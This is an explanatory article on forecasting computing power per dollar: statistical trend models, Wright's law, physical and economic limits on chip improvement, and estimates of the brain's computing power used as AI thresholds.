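Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies, including crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear electricity. Of their examples, coal has the longest record. Its inflation-adjusted price has moved within a factor of about three over 150 years and is now roughly what it was in 1890. Its price history is statistically indistinguishable from a random walk with no drift. They also report that the prices of more than a hundred minerals have been similarly flat, changing by less than a factor of ten over a century.

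Coal also limits how far the cost of coal-fired electricity can fall. Fuel and the power stations themselves each account for about 40% of that cost. If coal stays at the same price and stations burn it no more efficiently, free power stations would lower the cost by only about 40%, and removing every cost except fuel would lower it by about 60%.

Nuclear power is a better comparison for computing because it was a new technology with a large research effort behind it. The first commercial plant opened in 1956, and solar panels found their first practical use, on a satellite, two years later. A solar module cost about 2,330 times less per watt in 2013 than in 1956, while nuclear electricity became two to three times more expensive. For several decades, experts underestimated American nuclear costs by a factor of about three.

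So newness and investment don't guarantee falling costs. The evidence that computing power per dollar will keep growing has to come from computing's own record, which is much better than coal's or nuclear power's.

### The chance of reaching a threshold

Computing power per dollar rises as the cost of computing falls, so a favourable drift is now positive. On the logarithmic scale, a target of 1,000 times the starting value is a distance *a* = ln 1,000 ≈ 6.91 above the start. If the drift is positive and never changes, the random walk is certain to reach the target, however noisy it is. *First-passage time distribution of a Brownian motion* (2023) notes that the probabilities of all possible crossing dates add up to one unless the drift points away from the target.

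The crossing date then follows what statisticians call an inverse Gaussian distribution. *Two stochastic versions of the Arps curve decline* (2024) gives its mean and variance for a noise of one. Rescaled to a noise of K, they are

mean = a/μ

variance = aK²/μ³

With μ at 0.40 and K at 0.30, the mean wait for a thousandfold gain is 17.3 years, with a standard deviation of 3.1 years and a 90% chance of falling between about 13 and 23 years. (The formulas treat time as continuous. Counting in whole years adds less than a year to the mean.) A millionfold gain takes 34.5 years on average with a standard deviation of 4.4 years, so the uncertainty grows more slowly than the wait. Noise alone therefore gives little reason to doubt the claim that growth will pass any fixed target.

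With no drift, the walk still reaches every target eventually, but the average wait is infinite. A price with no trend and yearly noise K of 0.1 has an even chance of falling a thousandfold within about 10,500 years. If the drift μ is unfavourable, the chance of ever reaching a target at log distance a is e^(−2|μ|a/K²). If computing power per dollar declines by an average of 1% a year and K is 0.30, there is a 22% chance of a thousandfold gain at some point. If the decline is 5% a year, the chance is less than one in a thousand.

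In practice the forecaster has only an estimate of the drift, with a standard error of K/√m. Without other information, there is some chance that the true drift is negative. The table gives that chance for three estimated growth rates. In nearly all cases where the drift is negative, computing power per dollar would never reach 1,000 times its starting value.

| Estimated growth | Yearly noise K | 5 years of changes | 10 years | 20 years |
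|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% a year | 0.30 | 0.1% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 10% a year | 0.15 | 8% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 3% a year | 0.15 | 33% | 27% | 19% |

The hindcasts suggest doubling the variance, which has the same effect as halving the length of the record. The chance for 10% growth over ten years then rises from 2% to 8%. The 3% row matches the growth that Coyle and Hampton found for CPUs between 2015 and 2022, although its noise level is Farmer and Lafond's estimate for solar modules. With seven years of such data, a forecaster couldn't be confident that computing power per dollar was rising at all.

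Even a well-established trend may bring no progress over a limited period. Solar modules had been getting cheaper by about 10% a year for 33 years, yet Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that they would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

The table assumes that the drift never changes. Twenty years of fast growth make it very unlikely that the drift was negative during those years, but don't rule out a later change.

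### Wright's law

Farmer and Lafond's model makes costs depend only on time. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of airplanes, proposed that they depend on how many units manufacturers have made. Under Wright's law,

cost = A × Z^(−b)

where Z is cumulative production, the number of units made so far, and A and b are constants. Each doubling of Z multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimate b at 0.38 for solar modules and 0.85 for transistors, so each doubling lowers the cost by 23% and about 45% respectively. The usual explanation is that firms find improvements as they gain experience. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) gives the Ford Model T as a car whose cost followed the law quite well.

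In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues used hindcasts for 62 technologies to compare Wright's law with a general form of Moore's law, in which costs fall exponentially with time, and with four other formulas. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. Lafond and colleagues compared random-walk versions of the two laws on 51 technologies, and Wright's law again forecast only slightly better. Their test also gave Wright's law the actual future production figures, which real forecasters don't have.

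The laws perform alike because production of nearly all these technologies grew exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a constant logarithmic rate r, then under Wright's law costs fall at the constant rate b × r, as in Moore's law. For transistors, b × r is 0.849 × 0.582 = 0.494, almost exactly the measured rate of 0.498. Cumulative production is even harder to distinguish from a steady trend than yearly production, because one bad year changes the total very little.

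Researchers can tell the two laws apart only with enough technologies whose production did not grow exponentially, and the 2013 database had too few. The laws' forecasts differ greatly once a technology's production stops growing. If production has been growing at a rate g and then stays level, cumulative production after t years is (1 + gt) times what it was when growth stopped. The table applies this to transistors, with g = 0.58.

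| Fall in cost | Production keeps growing | Production stays level |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 4.6 years | 24 years |
| Hundredfold | 9.2 years | 390 years |
| Thousandfold | 13.9 years | 5,900 years |

If production stays level, the rate of improvement falls roughly as 1/t, which is slow enough that costs still pass every target eventually. If production shrinks, they may not. With production falling by 5% a year, cumulative production could never exceed about 12 times its value when production peaked, and the cost of a transistor could never fall more than about 8.4-fold. Under Wright's law, then, computing power per dollar will pass any fixed target only if cumulative production grows without limit.

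Production may not cause costs to fall, because lower prices also increase sales, which would produce the same correlation between production and cost. Lafond and colleagues cite research on technologies that kept getting exponentially cheaper although experience, measured by patents, didn't grow exponentially. If production isn't the cause, costs could go on falling after sales level off.

### From 2000 to 2025

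A forecaster in 2000 had good reason to expect computing power per dollar to grow rapidly. Nordhaus estimated in 2001 that it had grown by around 80% a year since 1980, and Moravec and Gray estimated that it doubled every year. The table extends these rates over 25 years and compares the results with the recorded gain. The recorded gains are approximate because they combine growth rates from several price series, none of which covers the whole period with one method.

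| Basis | Gain from 2000 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Forecast: doubling every year | 34 million-fold |
| Forecast: Kurzweil's formula | 20 million-fold |
| Forecast: 80% a year | 2.4 million-fold |
| Record: CPUs to 2006, then GPUs | about 3,000-fold |
| Record: CPUs and GPUs combined, with the largest GPU share | about 500-fold |
| Record: CPUs alone | about 100-fold |

The 3,000-fold figure uses Coyle and Hampton's CPU rates up to 2006, Epoch AI's 33% a year for GPUs up to 2023, and 49% a year after that. It falls within the range of 320-fold to 5,800-fold implied by the doubling times of two to three years that *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* attributes to other analysts. The two CPU-based figures extend rates measured up to 2022.

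Even the lowest forecast is about 800 times the highest of these recorded gains. The error is less striking when measured in years. Growth of 80% a year would have produced a thousandfold gain by late 2011, but the combined CPU and GPU record reaches it at about the end of 2021, ten years late.

A forecaster using Farmer and Lafond's formula would have had some warning. With 20 years of data, a horizon of 25 years, and K at 0.35, the value on one of their fitted curves for a technology improving at 80% a year, the standard deviation is a factor of 14. Doubling the variance raises it to a factor of 41. Two standard deviations either side of the 2.4 million-fold forecast then give a range from 1,400-fold to 4 billion-fold. The 3,000-fold gain for a buyer who moved to GPUs is near the bottom of this range, and both CPU-based gains are below it, so only the CPU slowdown was larger than the model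 would suggest. Even with hindsight, the date of the slowdown is uncertain. The peer-reviewed version of Coyle and Hampton's study, *21st century progress in computing* (listed under Hampton), moves it from the mid-2010s to 2010.

The 3,000-fold figure may be too low, because chaining growth rates leaves out any sudden gain from moving to a different kind of chip. A $1,000 personal computer of 1997 performed about 100 MIPS, or roughly 1.4 × 10⁸ FLOP/s by Sandberg and Bostrom's conversion, while $1,000 spent on AMD's RX 7600 in 2023 bought 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. After inflation, this direct comparison gives about a millionfold gain in 26 years, which is a quarter of the gain from 80% annual growth and a sixtieth of the gain from yearly doubling. The comparison exaggerates the gain because it sets the measured speed of a whole computer against the peak speed of a graphics card alone, and it applies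 only to programs that can run on such a card.

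## Whether the growth can last

The rapid growth that forecasters extended from 2000 came about because each time chipmakers shrank their transistors, the transistors became cheaper, faster and more energy-efficient. Around 2005, shrinking transistors stopped bringing all three gains at once. Computing power per dollar has kept growing since then, but partly through methods that chipmakers can use only a limited number of times.

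### Dennard scaling

In 1974 Robert Dennard and other engineers at IBM worked out what happens when a transistor's dimensions and voltage shrink by the same factor. Their result is now known as Dennard scaling. In a typical new generation of chips this factor was about 0.7. Each transistor then takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on a chip. It also switches in 0.7 of the time, so the chip can run about 1.4 times as fast.

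The power that a switching transistor uses is

power = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt), V is the voltage and f is the number of switches per second. C and V both fall to 0.7 of their old values and f rises 1.4-fold, so power falls to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, or about half. Since the area also halves, each square millimetre of chip gives off as much heat as before. A chip of the same size can do 2.8 times as many operations per second without using more power. If the chip costs the same and a new generation arrives every two years, computing power per dollar grows by 67% a year. Doubling the number of transistors without speeding them up would give only 41%.

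This stopped because chipmakers couldn't keep lowering the voltage. A transistor still leaks a little current when it is off. At room temperature, even an ideal transistor needs 60 millivolts to change its current tenfold, and this figure depends on temperature, not size. Each time designers lower the voltage at which a transistor switches on by 60 millivolts, the leakage therefore grows by up to ten times.

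If the voltage stays the same and the clock still speeds up 1.4-fold, each transistor uses about as much power as before, so a chip with twice as many gives off twice the heat. Intel cancelled two processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, in 2004 because of this problem, and clock speeds soon levelled off. Even at a constant clock speed, heat per square millimetre rises 1.4-fold per generation, or more than fivefold over five generations. Designers often have to leave part of a chip idle to keep it cool.

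Engineers later solved much of the leakage problem. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calculates that the H100's 80 billion transistors would leak about 520 watts if they were an older type, which is most of the chip's rated power of 700 watts. With the FinFET, a transistor design that spread in the 2010s, the figure is about a hundredth of a watt. But voltages have stayed near 0.7 volts, and clock speeds have not resumed their old growth.

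### What replaced it

Chipmakers used the extra transistors to build more processors on each chip instead of faster ones. This helps only with work that can be divided among processors. If 5% of a program has to run one step at a time, no number of processors can make it more than 20 times faster, a limit known as Amdahl's law. The arithmetic in AI programs divides very well, which is why GPUs suit it. Even then, adding processors raises computing power per dollar only while transistors keep getting cheaper. If they stop, a chip with twice as many processors costs about twice as much.

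Specialised circuits do more arithmetic with the same transistors. NVIDIA's first tensor cores, introduced in 2017, performed 64 multiplications and additions per clock tick, and later ones handle larger blocks of numbers. According to Ho and colleagues, the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per tick. They guess that at least a third of the chip serves 16-bit arithmetic, while a bare 16-bit multiplier needs roughly 4,800 transistors. Filling that third with bare multipliers could therefore make 16-bit arithmetic about ten times as fast with the same number of transistors. Real chips can't get that far, because they also need circuits to control the work and store data.

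Precision has even less room to fall. NVIDIA's chips have gone from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers, and two more halvings would leave a single bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that the number of bits can keep falling.

NVIDIA has also made its chips larger and increased the power they use. The power rating of its fastest data-centre chip rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025. Its largest chips had nearly reached the largest area that chipmaking equipment can print in one piece, so since 2024 it has joined several pieces of silicon into one processor. Smaller pieces are less likely to contain a defect, which saves some money, but most of the extra speed comes from buying more silicon. The speed of these chips has grown almost as fast as that of Intel's desktop processors did in the late 1990s, but Dennard scaling gave Intel's customers much of that speed without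 extra power.

### The cost of a transistor

Growth in computing power per dollar now depends heavily on whether transistors keep getting cheaper. Manufacturers don't disclose their costs, so outsiders infer them from selling prices. In the older data that Lafond and colleagues used, the number of transistors a dollar bought grew by about 65% a year.

Transistors per dollar have grown much more slowly in NVIDIA's recent chips. The P100 of 2016 has 15.3 billion transistors and the GPU in the GB300 has 208 billion, 13.6 times as many. Epoch AI puts the GB300's price at 5.5 times the P100's after inflation, so a dollar buys only about 2.5 times as many transistors. That is growth of 11% a year over nine years. At the old rate, a dollar would have bought 88 times as many.

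NVIDIA's profits explain part of this. Suppose half of the P100's price was profit, and 80 to 90% of the GB300's, the share that some reports give for its scarce chips. The number of transistors per dollar of manufacturing cost would then have risen six- to twelvefold, or by 22 to 32% a year. This is still far below the old rate. (The prices also include memory, so the cost of the transistors themselves may have fallen faster.)

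Computing power per dollar rose about 37-fold between these two chips. If transistors per dollar account for a factor of 2.5, the remaining factor of 15 comes from doing more with each transistor, through tensor cores, lower precision and higher clock speeds. Most of the improvement since 2016 has therefore come from methods that have limited room for further gains.

Transistors may not shrink much further. In the industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite, the distance between neighbouring transistor gates falls from 48 nanometres to 38 by 2037. If all other dimensions shrank in proportion, a chip of the same area would hold only 1.6 times as many transistors, compared with about 180 times as many after 15 years at Moore's 1975 rate. Stacking transistors in layers could add more, but it lowers the cost per transistor only if each layer is cheaper to make than a separate chip.

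### Factories and researchers

Chips with smaller transistors also require more expensive factories. Rock's law, named after Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel, holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. The actual growth seems to have been slightly slower. According to Moravec, commentators in 1996 worried that a new plant would soon cost a prohibitive $1 billion. A large Samsung plant planned in 2015 cost about $14 billion, which implies a doubling every five years.

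Rising factory costs don't make transistors more expensive if output per factory grows faster, as it did for decades. Moravec argued that plants were costly because the industry had become so large and competitive, and that cheaper plants could make the same chips in smaller quantities at a higher cost per chip. But the market has to be large enough to pay for the factory. If factory costs doubled every four years, one factory would cost $1 trillion by about 2040 and as much as current annual world economic output by the late 2060s. Factory costs must therefore stop growing so fast within a few decades, regardless of how transistor technology develops.

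Research has become more expensive too. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In an earlier version of the study, reported in The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), research productivity, defined as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, fell by 6.8% a year in the semiconductor industry. The industry therefore had to double its researchers about every ten years to keep growth constant.

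If the number of researchers stopped growing, future progress would depend on why research productivity falls. If productivity falls with time alone, the growth rate would halve every ten years. Starting at 37% a year, computing power per dollar would then level off at around 90 times its initial value. But if productivity falls because each doubling is harder than the one before, slower progress would also slow the decline in productivity. The growth rate would halve after about 15 years and then fall roughly as 1/t, slowly enough for computing power per dollar to eventually pass any target that physics allows. The historical figures can't show which explanation is right, because chips improved as time passed.

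Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses the second explanation. Its equation for the growth rate of computing power per dollar, leaving out physical limits, is

growth rate = θ × H^(−φ) × I^λ

where H is computing power per dollar, I is yearly spending on hardware research, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ, set at 0.0769, measures how much harder progress becomes as H rises. The exponent λ, set at 0.14, measures how much extra spending helps. The model starts with a logarithmic growth rate of 27.5% a year and research spending of $100 billion. With these values, spending has to double about every 4.6 years to keep growth constant, and would reach $100 trillion a year after about 46 years.

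If spending stays at $100 billion instead, the growth rate takes 47 years to halve, and by then computing power per dollar has risen about 8,000-fold. Bloom and colleagues' estimate implies a much less optimistic 15 years. But the evidence for GATE's exponents is weak. Epoch AI derived them partly from a study of how researchers improved Stockfish, a chess program.

### The record of failed warnings

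Moravec and Kurzweil knew that chips would meet obstacles, but they replied that people had wrongly predicted the end of the trend before. Moravec's main example is the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were approaching 3 micrometres, not much more than the wavelength of the light that printed them. Engineers warned that the number of impurity atoms would soon vary too much from one component to the next. They also warned that signals would leak between wires, that radiation would corrupt the smaller memory cells, and that chips would give off too much heat to remove.

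Progress sped up instead. Chipmakers switched to light of shorter wavelength, placed impurities more precisely, lowered voltages, and improved insulation and cooling. According to Moravec, many of these solutions had been available in research laboratories for years, while the engineers who wrote the warnings were busy perfecting existing processes. He expected the same to happen after a new wave of articles in 1996 suggested that progress might end within about a decade.

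This record is good evidence against the claim that growth must stop because engineers can't yet see a way past the next obstacle. The industry had a strong financial incentive to find solutions, and it usually did. But Bloom and colleagues' figures show that the solutions required more and more research, so the record doesn't establish that the industry will be able to afford the next one.

The warnings of 1996 were also partly right. They included rising heat and electrons leaking from very small transistors, and within a decade these two problems had ended Dennard scaling. Chips continued to improve, but growth in computing power per dollar slowed sharply for CPUs. Continued progress therefore doesn't make every warning a failure, and a large slowdown affects a forecast of when a threshold will be reached almost as much as a stop would.

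Moravec's solutions of the 1970s also improved a technology already in use, so they are weaker evidence about what happens when a technology reaches its limits and another has to replace it. Kurzweil's history has four such changes, from electromechanical calculators to relays, then to vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Given four successes and no failures, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next change succeeds at 5/6. The chance that the next k changes all succeed is 5/(5 + k), which is one half for five changes and one fifth for twenty. These figures are rough because the rule assumes that all the changes are alike and that nothing else is known about them. They are probably too high, because Moravec and Kurzweil studied computing after it had already succeeded. Still, the rule shows that the next change can be likely to succeed even when an endless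 series of successes is very unlikely.

Moravec also expected quantum interference devices to be the next technology, with chips including a growing number of them by about 2008. These switches use the wave behaviour of single electrons and work better as they get smaller. He expected them to pack more than a thousand times as densely as the circuits of 1998 and to speed up progress further. They did not take over, and the H100 still uses transistors that switch by moving electric charge, as the chips of 1998 did. Engineers kept improving the old technology instead, which supports Moravec's optimism about their ingenuity.

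### The minimum energy of a computation

Energy sets a limit that depends less on guesses about ingenuity. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit must release at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Erasing turns two possible states into one, and the lost information has to leave the device as heat. At 300 kelvin, close to room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. (Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is kT without the factor ln 2, but this doesn't affect their result.)

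Present chips can't get near this minimum. A transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times as much energy to hold a bit reliably against random heat, one operation switches many transistors, and the wires between them need charging. Ho and colleagues estimate the lowest possible energy per operation as

energy = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

The first term is for transistors and the second for wires. They chose a plausible range for each quantity in a chip designed entirely for energy efficiency and 4-bit arithmetic.

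| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Q, energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules | 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| N, transistors switched per operation, each with one wire | 30 | 3,000 |
| C, capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ farads | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads |
| L, length of each wire | 12.5 nanometres | 190 nanometres |
| V, voltage | 0.1 volts | 0.6 volts |

They then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges. The central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, with a standard deviation of a factor of five. At that efficiency, each operation would still use about 74,000 times Landauer's minimum energy for erasing one bit.

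Ho and colleagues conclude that energy efficiency can improve about 207-fold over the H100. Much of this would have to come from lower voltage, since going from 0.7 to 0.1 volts cuts the energy used in the wires by a factor of 49. Chipmakers have struggled to lower voltage since 2005. The estimate leaves out the energy needed to fetch data from separate memory chips. By Ho and colleagues' figures, fetching one 16-bit number takes about 500 times as much energy as one operation on it, so the efficiency limit is much lower for a program that often needs new data.

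Ho and colleagues assume that a 4-bit operation needs a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one, which lets them compare their 4-bit limit with the H100's 16-bit speed. The B300 saves less energy than that, performing only about six times as many 4-bit as 16-bit operations per second at the same rated power. Its 4-bit speed is about 370 times below the limit, while its 16-bit speed, converted using their assumption, is about 140 times below.

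Energy efficiency could reach this limit fairly soon. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for GPUs in 32-bit arithmetic. At that rate, a 207-fold improvement on the H100 of 2022 would take until about 2043. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit operations per joule grew 55% a year among NVIDIA's fastest chips, which would bring the date forward to 2034. A fivefold error in the limit would move the first date by about six years and the second by about four. But progress has recently been slower. The B300 performs about 1.45 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as the H100, a gain of 13% a year.

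### From energy to a ceiling on computing power per dollar

The purchase price of a chip leaves out electricity, so a limit on energy doesn't strictly limit FLOP/s per dollar of hardware, but users have to pay for both. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 bought for $30,000 uses about $3,000 of electricity in five years, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If chips became free but no more energy-efficient, the total cost would fall only 11-fold. If they also became 207 times as efficient, it would fall about 2,200-fold. Any further reduction would require cheaper electricity or a different kind of chip.

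GATE has a higher ceiling, 10²³ FLOP per year for each dollar, compared with about 10¹⁸ now. The present figure is for an H100 running continuously at its peak 16-bit speed. Epoch AI derived the ceiling in three steps:

1. It took about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule from Ho and colleagues.
2. It assumed that electricity would fall from 10 cents to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. A dollar then buys 3.6 × 10⁸ joules, enough for about 10²⁴ operations.
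3. It spread these operations over a ten-year life for the hardware, which gives 10²³ a year.

The ceiling is 100,000 times the present level. Steady growth would close this gap in

ln 100,000 / ln 1.37 ≈ 37 years

at 37% a year, the rate for NVIDIA's fastest chips, and in about 29 years at 49%, the rate that Epoch AI found for AI chips bought since 2023. GATE allows the ceiling to lie anywhere between 10²¹ and 10²⁵. At 49% a year, growth would reach the lower figure in 17 years and the higher in 40.

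The 100,000-fold gap is overstated because it compares a ceiling for 4-bit operations with a present figure for 16-bit ones. With 16-bit operations on both sides, the gap is about 10,000-fold, which takes 29 years to close at 37% annual growth and 23 years at 49%. If electricity stays at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the ceiling falls by another factor of ten.

Growth would probably slow before computing power per dollar reached the ceiling. GATE multiplies the growth rate by the share of the original gap to the ceiling that remains, measured in orders of magnitude, so growth is half as fast when half the gap remains. The table compares this with steady growth up to a ceiling of 10²³, assuming that research spending rises enough to prevent any other slowdown.

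| Gain over the present level | Steady 37% a year | 37%, slowing near the ceiling | Steady 49% a year | 49%, slowing near the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 7 years | 8 years | 6 years | 6 years |
| Thousandfold | 22 years | 34 years | 17 years | 26 years |
| 10,000-fold | 29 years | 59 years | 23 years | 46 years |
| 50,000-fold | 34 years | 103 years | 27 years | 81 years |
| 100,000-fold | 37 years | never | 29 years | never |

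The ceiling hardly delays nearby targets, but it doubles the wait for a target one-tenth as high as the ceiling. Forecasters who extend the trend line unchanged until it meets the ceiling will therefore expect the higher thresholds decades too early. GATE's rule for the slowdown is assumed, not measured, though, and growth could instead continue at full speed until shortly before the limit.

GATE also sets a limit on the total amount of computing on Earth. Chips running at Ho and colleagues' limit on 1% of the sunlight that reaches the planet could perform about 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, as much as six quadrillion H100s. Using more energy than that would risk heating the planet. The limit is remote, but lower prices and larger budgets cannot remove it.

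### Limits beyond present chips

The energy ceiling applies to chips that turn the energy of each switch into heat. Reversible computing avoids this in principle by never erasing information, which lets a circuit recover and reuse most of the energy. Landauer's minimum then no longer limits the number of operations per joule. Ho and colleagues exclude reversible computing because it would require substantial changes to chip design. If it worked, it could raise the ceiling a great deal, though users would still have to pay for the hardware.

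Other physical limits apply to any design. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that one kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ elementary operations per second, even if all its mass were available as energy. At 49% growth a year, a machine that starts at 10¹⁵ would reach that speed in about 200 years. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argued in 2004 that the accelerating expansion of the universe limits how much energy any civilisation can ever collect, and so how much it can compute. They concluded that Moore's law can't last more than about 600 years. These limits are too distant to affect forecasts for this century, but they refute the claim that growth will pass every fixed target.

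### The claim restated

Computing power per dollar will reach any threshold below the ceiling if growth lasts long enough, which is a weaker claim than that it will reach any fixed threshold. More exactly, if c is the present level, H the threshold and M the ceiling, the trend reaches H if H is less than M and the logarithmic growth rates of the coming years add up to at least ln(H/c). The second condition matters because growth can fade for economic reasons well below any physical limit.

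Kurzweil's thresholds fall below, within and above GATE's range of ceilings. His threshold for one human brain was 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000. If one calculation counts as one FLOP, that is about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP a year per dollar, below the lowest ceiling. His figure for the early 2030s, 10¹⁷ calculations per second, is about 3 × 10²¹, within the range, so present technology may or may not be able to reach it. The 10²⁶ calculations per second that he expected $1,000 to buy in the mid-2040s would be about 3 × 10³⁰, roughly 300,000 times the highest ceiling. Reaching it would require another change of technology, to one with a ceiling far above that of present chips.

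## Compute thresholds in AI forecasts and in law

Moravec and Kurzweil based their thresholds on the human brain, but nobody can measure a brain's computing power directly. Forecasters estimate it by scaling up from a small part of the brain or by counting its cells and the signals between them, and their results differ by many orders of magnitude. Lawmakers have instead set thresholds at round numbers of FLOP to identify the largest AI models.

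### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because its task is fairly well understood and engineers had written programs for similar tasks. The retina sends about a million signals down the optic nerve. In his account, each one reports an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to find one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

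1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

The last step, from the retina to the whole brain, is the weakest because it scales by volume. Moravec gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neurons would multiply the retina's 1,000 MIPS by only 1,000. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith 2020), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considers factors from 1,000 to a million, depending on whether the comparison is by mass, neurons, connections or energy use. Multiplying Moravec's figure for the retina by these factors gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the brain.

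Carlsmith also objects that the retina does more than detect edges and motion. For example, it can anticipate movement and adapt to changes in lighting. Neural networks that predict the retina's output would need perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to cover the whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. But these networks may well do more arithmetic than the task requires, and Carlsmith gives them little weight.

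Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its specialised chips did the work of a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his estimate. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But he had no independent evidence for that fraction, and one three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible if his estimate had been ten times higher.

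### Larger estimates

Moravec's target allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate one. He had in mind efficient programs that would imitate the combined function of groups of about a thousand neurons. Estimates rise quickly when forecasters require the simulation to include more biological detail.

Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ calculations per second in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* is also for reproducing what each region of the brain does. For simulating every neuron and connection, he estimated 10¹⁹ calculations per second by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each, 100 signals per second and 1,000 calculations per signal.

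Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for brain emulation (copying a particular brain in software), published by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, covers the whole range. The estimate for electrical activity, for example, divides the neurons into 10¹⁵ small compartments and assumes 1,000 operations per compartment at each of 10,000 time steps per second, which makes 10²² operations per second. The table gives the years when a $1 million machine would be fast enough, first if ordinary computers set the trend (a tenfold gain every 6.4 years) and then if supercomputers do (every 3.7 years).

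| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Year, ordinary computers | Year, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| Individual neurons that fire | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrical activity within neurons | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| Chemistry of metabolism | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

Nobody knows which level a working copy would need. According to Grace, the participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop thought 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s were the most plausible. The supercomputer dates have proved too early. In 2023, $1 million bought about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in AMD RX 7600 GPUs, about a twelfth of 10¹⁸. If FLOP/s per dollar grew by 26% a year, the rate Epoch AI found for best-value GPUs, $1 million would buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in about 2034, between the roadmap's two dates.

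Carlsmith asked how much computing power would be enough to do the same tasks as a brain, not how to copy one. He put most weight on counting signals. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other, and he thinks each neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He expects learning to fit within this range, and other kinds of signalling to add little because they are slower, rarer or less precise.

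Carlsmith compared this with two other methods. An image-recognition program needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to classify ten images a second, roughly a person's pace. Scaling that up from the small share of the brain that might do the same job to the whole brain gives 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, though he calls some of the inputs "very made-up". The brain's energy use suggests an upper limit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second by Landauer's principle. This doesn't strictly limit the FLOP/s needed to match the brain, which may not work by erasing bits as computers do, but several experts told him that the true requirement was far lower.

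Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. Even a perfect count of the brain's operations would not establish the minimum. He compares the problem to counting the bricks in an existing bridge, which doesn't show whether fewer would be enough.

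### How a large disagreement becomes a few decades

For some of these disagreements, the table shows how many more years it would take to reach the higher figure than the lower one. It uses two growth rates, the yearly doubling that Moravec and Kurzweil saw in the 1990s and the 49% a year that Epoch AI gives for recent AI chips.

| Estimates in FLOP/s or similar units | Ratio | Doubling every year | 49% a year |
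|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's 10¹⁴ and Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ | 100 | 7 years | 12 years |
| Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ | 1,000 | 10 years | 17 years |
| Carlsmith's 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ | 10,000 | 13 years | 23 years |
| Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ and 10²¹ | 1 million | 20 years | 35 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ | 10 million | 23 years | 40 years |

As in Bostrom's 1998 forecast, a thousandfold disagreement about the brain's computing power changes the forecast date by only a decade or two, so Sandberg and Bostrom considered exact numbers unnecessary. But their argument depends on fast growth in computing power per dollar. At the rate Coyle and Hampton found for CPUs between 2015 and 2022, the same disagreement would change the date by more than 200 years.

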